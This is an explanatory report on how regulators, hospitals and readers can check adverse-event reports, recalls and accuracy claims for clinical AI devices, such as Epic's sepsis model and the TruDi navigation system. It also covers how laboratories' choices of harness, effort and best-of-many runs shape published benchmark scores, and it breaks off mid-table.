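Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles first proposed in April 2025 replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking, vehicles stuck in the road and miles travelled. A company has less room to dispute whether a car was stuck than whether a driver needed to take over. It can still influence the hard-braking count if it helps set the threshold for what counts as hard braking.

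## Checking harm reports for clinical AI

An adverse event report is a notice to a health regulator that a medical device may have caused or contributed to harm, or that it malfunctioned. In the United States these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, MAUDE received 5.1 million reports between 2015 and 2019, of which only 215 concerned software that is a medical device in its own right. The low count may mean that the software is very safe, that companies are withholding reports, or that the harm it does seldom takes a form that anyone would report.

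### Who has to report

In medicine the hospital is the operator and the manufacturer is usually the developer. Most of the duty to report falls on the manufacturer, which often knows only what hospitals tell it. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main rules:

| Who | Event | Report to | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
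| Manufacturer | Malfunction likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
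| Hospital | Malfunction | Optional | None |

Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same reporting duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices have none. Individual clinicians and patients may report to the FDA voluntarily. If a hospital notices that its software has stopped flagging urgent scans, and no patient has died or been seriously injured, it does not have to tell anyone. The manufacturer would have to report the same fault, but only after learning of it.

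The deadline also leaves more room for judgement than the one for vehicle crashes, which an unverified allegation is enough to start under the General Order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024) treats a manufacturer or hospital as aware of an event once it has information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable one. A company that doubts a complaint can therefore argue that its 30 days have not begun.

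Counts from MAUDE can be too high or too low. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, while some manufacturers may combine many malfunctions into one quarterly summary. The entries also don't show how much a device was used, such as the number of patients scanned. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE by the end of May 2026 with a system that draws charts automatically and goes back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's public search covers only the last decade. But as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out, the duties to report stay the same, so the new system will mostly make it easier to search the reports that companies and hospitals choose or have to send.

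### Why an AI fault rarely becomes a report

The rules date from a time when devices were mostly hardware. If a pump stops or a hip implant cracks, the people present can see that something has failed. A faulty prediction is harder to recognize, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that alone doesn't show a malfunction, because the software also gave a 20% chance of no disease. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case would reveal the error.

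An invented example shows how many patients it can take to detect a rise in errors. A hospital buys software that looks for strokes on brain scans and, according to the manufacturer, misses 5% of them. After a scanner upgrade it misses 10%. Over some months the hospital has 40 stroke patients, and the software misses four of them instead of the expected two. This is weak evidence of a problem, because software working as promised would miss four or more about one time in seven. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, they would find 40 misses among 400 strokes where they expected 20, and chance would produce that less than once in 10,000. Reports of single events don't allow this comparison. Each doctor sees an error of the kind the manufacturer had warned about, and even if all 40 misses were reported, the FDA would not know how many strokes the software had caught.

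Some of those misses may be reportable anyway, because a delayed diagnosis can cause serious injury. But if the doctor who reads the scan catches the stroke, nobody is hurt, and if the doctor misses it too, the hospital may blame the doctor. Babic and colleagues add that doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, and that neither the doctors nor the manufacturer would think of that as an adverse event.

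Clinicians often don't report even the faults they recognise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about medical devices in general. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys and the two figures come from partly different groups, so the gap is only a rough guide. Legal protection might encourage more clinicians to report.

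### What the AI reports contain

The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. Babic and colleagues matched devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to MAUDE and ended with 823 devices and 943 reports. BioMérieux's laboratory system for identifying microbes had 319 of the reports and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275, together 594, or 63%. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four most common product types in their own table account for only 82% of the reports.

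Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may have more customers or may be unusually diligent about reporting. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a consultancy's blog post, gives two examples of diligence. The maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, reported small problems more than 90 times, and HeartFlow, which models blood flow in the heart, reviews its own results and reports possible misses. Raw counts would make both look worse, as they do carmakers with good telemetry.

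A small number of reports can be just as misleading. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, had only two. In both, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the people who needed it.

Many reports lack the basic facts an investigator would need, and Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices were less complete than reports on devices in general:

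| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts in the second row give 65%, not 73%, which is still well above the general figure. The location matters more for AI than for most devices, because software that works well in one hospital may do badly on another's patients. The gaps are not always the manufacturer's fault. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot, and in another report the user had not answered repeated attempts at contact.

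A field in a report can be wrong even when it is filled in. MAUDE sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of reports on AI devices are classed as malfunctions. Both deaths involved users of the Dario monitor, and both narratives indicate that the monitor was not to blame. HeartFlow reported an injury after its analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The company investigated and found that a human analyst had made the mistake. These companies perhaps reported more than they had to, so their reports are not examples of shading.

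Determining whether AI contributed to an event is harder still. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events, in which 82% involved problems in acquiring the data the AI needed and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. The reports probably understate the algorithms' share, because users can spot a blurred image much more easily than a bad prediction.

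The manufacturer usually investigates reports on its own device, and outsiders can seldom check its conclusions. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed and had told the FDA that some came from "user confusion", but it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but anyone relying on the public file can't check its conclusion about the other 15.

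### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. For software, a recall often means installing a new version rather than taking the product off the market.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of them. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls, or 43%, within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers but did not offer others.

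Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, or about 0.33 recalls per device compared with 0.03 for private companies. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a device having any recall were still 5.9 times as high for listed companies (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early.

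The difference could simply reflect how many units are in use. Listed companies probably have far more of them, and more users find more faults. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so they can't rule it out. A large company may also have more staff looking for problems. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. This may matter a good deal for AI, since a company can fix a fault overnight and describe the fix as routine.

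The second recall study is more directly relevant to whether the reports work. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

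For 826 of the 903 devices, Ren and colleagues found nothing in either source. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, so about half of all the recalls involved a device with no matching report or notice. Some manufacturers may have found the fault in their own tests before it affected anyone. The researchers also searched by device and company name, so they may have missed reports that used a different name. Even so, an overseer who took an empty MAUDE search to mean that a device had no faults would have been wrong about these 22 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly reports that 5.8% of the AI devices in its sample had a recall but only 5.2% had any adverse event report. Both shares were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route, which could reflect safer products or faults that are harder to notice.

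Ren and colleagues put more emphasis on clinical evidence, but their finding about it is less certain. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those where the information was missing. After adjustment for other factors, missing information was associated with 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Combining software with hardware was a much stronger predictor, with 4.45 times the risk (1.92 to 10.66).

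### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software. According to Reuters, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100. These describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly happened after the system gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

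Nobody outside the company knows how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so the rise from fewer than three reports a year to roughly 25 may not mean that it became more dangerous. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead people to report events they would not have reported before.

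The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. One of them, Donna Fernihough, also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. She says the surgeon, who operated on both women, had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters couldn't establish whether he did, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. The surgeon was not a neutral party, since Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024.

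Acclarent denies the allegations and argues in court that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. Integra sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

Integra is right about what a single report can prove, and the FDA gives a similar warning about its own database. However, there is official evidence of at least one fault in the software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that Acclarent began a recall in September 2023 because the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent said the possible results included cerebrospinal fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA gave the cause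 as "Software Design Change".

The recall doesn't prove or disprove the claims in the lawsuits. It covered 141 units running one version of the software with two models of curette, while both women had operations that use a balloon to widen the sinus. The FDA's record also doesn't mention AI. According to Reuters, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. Showing an instrument's position was already a basic task of navigation systems, so a wrong position on the screen could come from the AI, the tracking or some other change in the software.

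The display fault is therefore well established. The claim that TruDi injured these patients is an allegation, and the claim that its AI caused the injuries is a further allegation with less evidence. An investigator would need the system's logs from each operation, including the software version and whether the AI features were on. They would also need the number of operations before and after the change to tell whether the rise in reports was real. The public database contains none of this information.

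### Finding out whether a company held reports back

The clearest case of late reporting involves iRhythm's Zio AT, a patch that sends heart recordings to the company, whose AI software analyses them. The patch could send only a limited number of recordings. Once it reached the limit, it stopped sending events that the patient hadn't felt, without alerting the patient. FDA inspectors noted that iRhythm had known of the problem since 2019. As RAPS (2023) reports, the agency found that the company learned in October 2021 of at least two deaths among users but did not report them until September 2022. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) dates the inspection to July and August 2022, so iRhythm reported the deaths only after the inspection.

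The FDA found that iRhythm reported late, but did not find that it meant to hide the deaths. The agency also faulted the company's written procedures for reporting, and poor procedures could explain the delay. FDAnews' *FDA Gives Warning Letter to iRhythm for Mislabeled Device, Unreported Deaths* quotes iRhythm as saying that it had already acted on some of the findings and would address the rest. The device's fault was easy to recognise once somebody looked, because the patch stopped transmitting at a fixed limit. Inspectors would have had much more trouble finding an error if the AI had slightly misread every hundredth recording.

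Late reports are common for medical devices of every kind. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports filed between 2019 and 2022 for a study in the *BMJ*. According to MedTech Dive, manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time and took more than 180 days after learning of the event to file 9.1%. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. That suggests problems at particular companies more than a general difficulty with the rules, but the dates alone don't show whether those companies had a backlog or chose to wait.

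There is little evidence of deliberate under-reporting for AI in particular. Hardian Health counted 244 stand-alone AI devices, most of them for radiology, in product groups with no adverse event reports or recalls. It concludes that neither manufacturers nor users are reporting. The count isn't fully reliable, since Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of those groups, but the near absence of reports is hard to explain when everyone expects the software to be wrong some of the time. Still, reports would be missing whether manufacturers suppressed complaints or doctors didn't report the errors they saw.

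An overseer with the power to inspect can tell these apart by looking at the manufacturer's complaint file. The FDA requires manufacturers to record every complaint about a device's performance, including spoken ones, and to evaluate whether it is reportable. After the FDA's findings, iRhythm reviewed nearly a million complaints, according to MassDevice. If the file holds many complaints of wrong results and the company has reported none of them, the inspector should read the reasons it gave at the time. Some will reflect honest disagreement. In 2024, for instance, iRhythm and the FDA differed over whether skin irritation from the patch was reportable, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'*. If the company decided against reporting in every doubtful case, the inspector has reason to suspect favourable classification.

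An almost empty complaint file at a manufacturer suggests that hospitals are either not noticing errors or not passing them on. A hospital can run a small version of this check without special powers by listing the serious problems it reported to a manufacturer over the past year and searching the public database for each one. This won't reveal much about problems its staff never noticed. To find those, the hospital has to compare the software's predictions with what happened to its patients.

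## Checking accuracy claims for AI in hospitals

A hospital can check the accuracy figure its vendor quoted by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its own patients. The hospital's result can differ widely from the vendor's without anyone lying, because "accuracy" has several meanings, and the figure under each one depends on which patients the vendor counted.

### Why the same model does worse in another hospital

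Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Software that warns of sepsis gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis.

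The table applies these measures to 10,000 patients. The Michigan column scales down results from a University of Michigan test. The other column shows an invented hospital where sepsis is rarer but the software has the same sensitivity and specificity.

| | Michigan | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 664 | 200 |
| Sepsis, alert | 219 | 66 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 445 | 134 |
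| No sepsis, alert | 1,594 | 1,673 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 7,742 | 8,127 |
| Sensitivity | 219 / 664 = 33% | 66 / 200 = 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 219 / 1,813 = 12% | 66 / 1,739 = 4% |

To find one patient with sepsis, staff would have to check about eight patients with alerts at Michigan and 26 at the other hospital, although the software is no worse there.

The share of correct answers is even less informative. The software was correct for about 80% of the Michigan patients, but a program that never gave an alert would have been correct for about 93%.

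Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals, because some hospitals' patients are harder to classify. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The Epic model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick.

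Vendors often quote the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alert, but a hospital can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

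### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model it had built from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported in its documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while giving alerts for 18% of all patients.

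Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but thought the company's definition of sepsis had little clinical meaning.

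Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had not tuned the model first. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients, and it could not have changed the AUC.

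Epic and the researchers also drew opposite conclusions from the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, had triggered an alert, and had not received antibiotics in time. Epic described them as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that these patients were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

The researchers complained that vendors keep documents about their models' performance confidential. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that its customers can see the formula and the accuracy measurements. Customers could therefore check Epic's claim, but most outsiders could not.

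A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients tested whether the model was relying on doctors' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor first ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so an alert after that adds little.

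Epic responded to questions about its sepsis model's accuracy by citing published work in which the model reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. A weak predictor could still help in this way if its alerts prompted staff to follow a better routine, but the benefit would then come largely from the routine.

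### Epic's second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of the condition. It had begun the work in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022).

This time outsiders largely confirmed the vendor's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had installed the new version. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. The old version, which ran silently alongside it, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Wong and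 Singh had worked on the 2021 study, which makes their better result for the new version more convincing.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis, a measure called positive predictive value. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but its predictive value was 20%, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85 and sepsis was more than three times as common.

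By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital that quotes the 2026 results should first check which version it has.

### Pieces Technologies and an error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Pieces also claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

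The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have broken the state's deceptive trade practices law. In September 2024, Pieces and the state signed an assurance of voluntary compliance. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but Pieces told reporters that the agreement was not a financial settlement.

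Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its rate. It told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but his office can end it after one. The attorney general's claim that Pieces misled hospitals therefore remains an allegation, and hospitals still need independent evidence of the true rate.

A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is hard to verify. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work, or more than seven years for one person. If software does the checking instead, the measured rate leaves out every error the software fails to recognise.

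The number of severe errors implied by the rate also depends on its denominator. If the rate is per summary, the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces said it had produced would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it is per statement and a typical summary has 50 statements, they could contain up to about 2,700. The duty to define the metric is useful because a hospital can't tell which applies from the phrase "severe hallucination rate".

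### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

Many AI products need FDA clearance before hospitals can buy them, but clearance doesn't guarantee a published accuracy figure. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public information on 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and didn't mention whether there had been one for the other 180 (20%).

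Even the 505 summaries that reported a study often omitted its main results:

| Information | Share of the 505 summaries that include it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 49% |
| Sensitivity | 36% |
| Specificity | 35% |
| Results by sex | 29% |
| Results by age group | 23% |
| AUC | 16% |

A hospital could therefore find the sensitivity of only 183 of the 903 devices, about one in five. Many of the published scores were above 0.80. That could mean the devices are good, or that companies with good results are more willing to publish them.

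A missing study doesn't show that a manufacturer hid anything. The FDA cleared 97% of these devices through a route that requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't make clinical testing compulsory. Windecker and colleagues relied on public documents, so the FDA may have seen more than they did.

Studies of whether patients do better are even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched trial registers and journals for every AI device cleared by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

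### Why many hospitals don't test their models

If the vendor's evidence is thin, hospitals can test a model on data from their own patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% said they had used local data to evaluate the accuracy of at least a few models, and 71% had done so for most or all of their models. Only 58% said they monitored most or all of their models after installation.

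These figures probably overstate how much hospitals evaluate their models. About half of those surveyed responded, the survey didn't specify how thorough an evaluation had to be, and hospitals reported on their own conduct. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about 3% said they had evaluated none of their models.

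Hospitals with more money appear to test their AI much more. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 76% of those in a larger system had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. An earlier study of the same survey, described by Healthcare Dive, found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. A proper test needs an analyst to extract the scores and doctors to decide which patients had the condition, and a small hospital may not be able to spare either.

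A hospital may also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If the model catches 24 of the hospital's 40 sepsis patients in a year, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%.

Hospitals that rely on a vendor can more easily avoid measuring accuracy themselves. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their records system. That company may provide the model, the data and the only accuracy figure. But relying on a vendor doesn't always lead to neglect. Customers of Epic, the market leader, were more likely to test their models than other hospitals were (80% against 52%), perhaps because they are richer or because Epic makes testing easier.

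Epic has also paid hospitals to adopt its technology. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 STAT investigation that found payments of up to $1 million. Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and required a sepsis prediction model, but not necessarily Epic's. Under those terms, a hospital that switched off its model after tests showed it was useless might have needed a replacement to keep its grant. The grants continue. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions one of $755,000. None of this shows that any hospital avoided testing a model to protect its payment.

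### The dispute over monitoring devices in use

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices after hospitals install them, especially how to detect changes over time. Manufacturers opposed new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which wanted the agency to rely on the quality systems that companies must already have. The endoscope maker Olympus added that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

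The American Hospital Association (2025) asked for standards that would require vendors to measure performance after installation, with the level of effort based on risk. It also wanted the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports. According to 24x7, the association warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lack the resources for this work.

Manufacturers have a fair point that a second set of rules could duplicate the first, but complaints only reveal errors that somebody notices. Measuring accuracy requires both the software's logged predictions and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients. Each side's proposal would leave much of the cost with the other. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025), from an association of medical informatics specialists, proposes that institutions share data, which would also help hospitals with few cases.

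The two sides disagree less about the riskiest products. The Health Innovation Alliance, which also favoured existing rules, accepted that high-risk devices might need compulsory studies after release.

As far as public records show, the FDA has not yet issued a rule or guidance in response. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification that covers the monitoring of AI, but HIT Consultant reports that it is voluntary.

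### What to ask for

Checking an accuracy claim starts with the patient group. All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned Epic's model on their own past patients, so a hospital that installs it untuned can't assume it will get the same results. A vendor should also state whether its figures cover emergency patients, inpatients or both.

Checking an accuracy claim requires the threshold, and the sensitivity and positive predictive value at that threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients.

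The definition of a correct answer should include a time limit. At Michigan, 13% of the new model's high scores were followed by sepsis at some point in the stay, but only 3% were followed by it within 12 hours. The definition can also leave out the worst failures, which are the cases that both the staff and the model miss. The 2026 study counted sepsis only in patients who had received cultures and antibiotics, so it didn't count those cases as misses.

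Exclusions can change a result as much as the threshold does. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of prediction, but a hospital planning its staffing needs the lower number.

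The date of an accuracy test matters because patients and software both change. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts from Epic's first model rose 43% early in the pandemic while the number of patients fell 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

Finally, ask who did the measuring, who paid them, and whether they had the original scores or only the vendor's summary. A complete answer to all six questions can still be short. For Emory, Wong and colleagues' results would support this one:

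Researchers from the participating health systems and universities measured how well a locally tuned model predicted sepsis in 54,420 emergency and inpatient encounters at six hospitals in August and September 2024. With a threshold of 37, the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases, as defined by Sepsis-3, before onset. Of the patients with alerts, 25% had sepsis. These figures exclude the 9.8% of sepsis cases that began in the first hour without a blood count.

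## Checking benchmark results

When an AI laboratory releases a model, it publishes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The scores measure how a model did on chosen tasks, usually before release and with nobody depending on the answers, so they are not field data. Overseers still use them to judge how capable or dangerous a model is, and the laboratory that built the model often runs the tests.

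### How a laboratory produces a score

The laboratory picks a version of the model and connects it to a harness, the software that gives the model tasks and tools and controls what it remembers. The laboratory also writes a prompt and sets the reasoning effort, meaning how much computing the model may use on an answer. The model tries each task once or several times, a program or another model grades the answers, and the laboratory averages the grades.

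Each step involves a choice. The examples below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for a model launched in September 2026, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers ARC Prize's tests of the model. ARC Prize is the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | On two tests, the scores listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable belong to Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards |
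| Number of attempts | Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a software analysis test, at the first attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Tools and memory | Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another |
| Computing effort | With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Prompt | On a coding test, OpenAI told Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files |
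| Subset of tasks | On a test of computer use, OpenAI reported only the tasks that work without internet access |
| Settings for rivals | On a design test, Claude's scores reflect three modifications that Anthropic describes in its own documents |

The harness made the largest difference. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep written notes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

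OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness held its models back. This is a reasonable argument, since customers can use the same memory features. But OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The table also gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. OpenAI discloses Astra's harness in a footnote, but readers have to infer that the other models didn't use it.

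A model's score can depend on which company hosts it. The Decoder reports that in tests by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, the open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on a set of science questions through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off answers and length limits lower than the hosts had advertised.

### The gain from picking the best of many tries

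A laboratory can run a test many times, or on many variants of a model, and publish only the best result. Even if the variants are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest score will usually be a lucky one.

Suppose each of *N* equal variants gets a score with a normally distributed error. The probability that one variant scores less than *x* standard deviations above its true level is Φ(*x*), so the probability that all *N* do is Φ(*x*)^*N*. For 27 variants and two standard deviations, this is 0.9772²⁷, or about 0.54. The best of the 27 therefore has a 46% chance of beating its true level by more than two standard deviations, compared with 2.3% for a single variant. The average gain grows quickly at first and then slowly:

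| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
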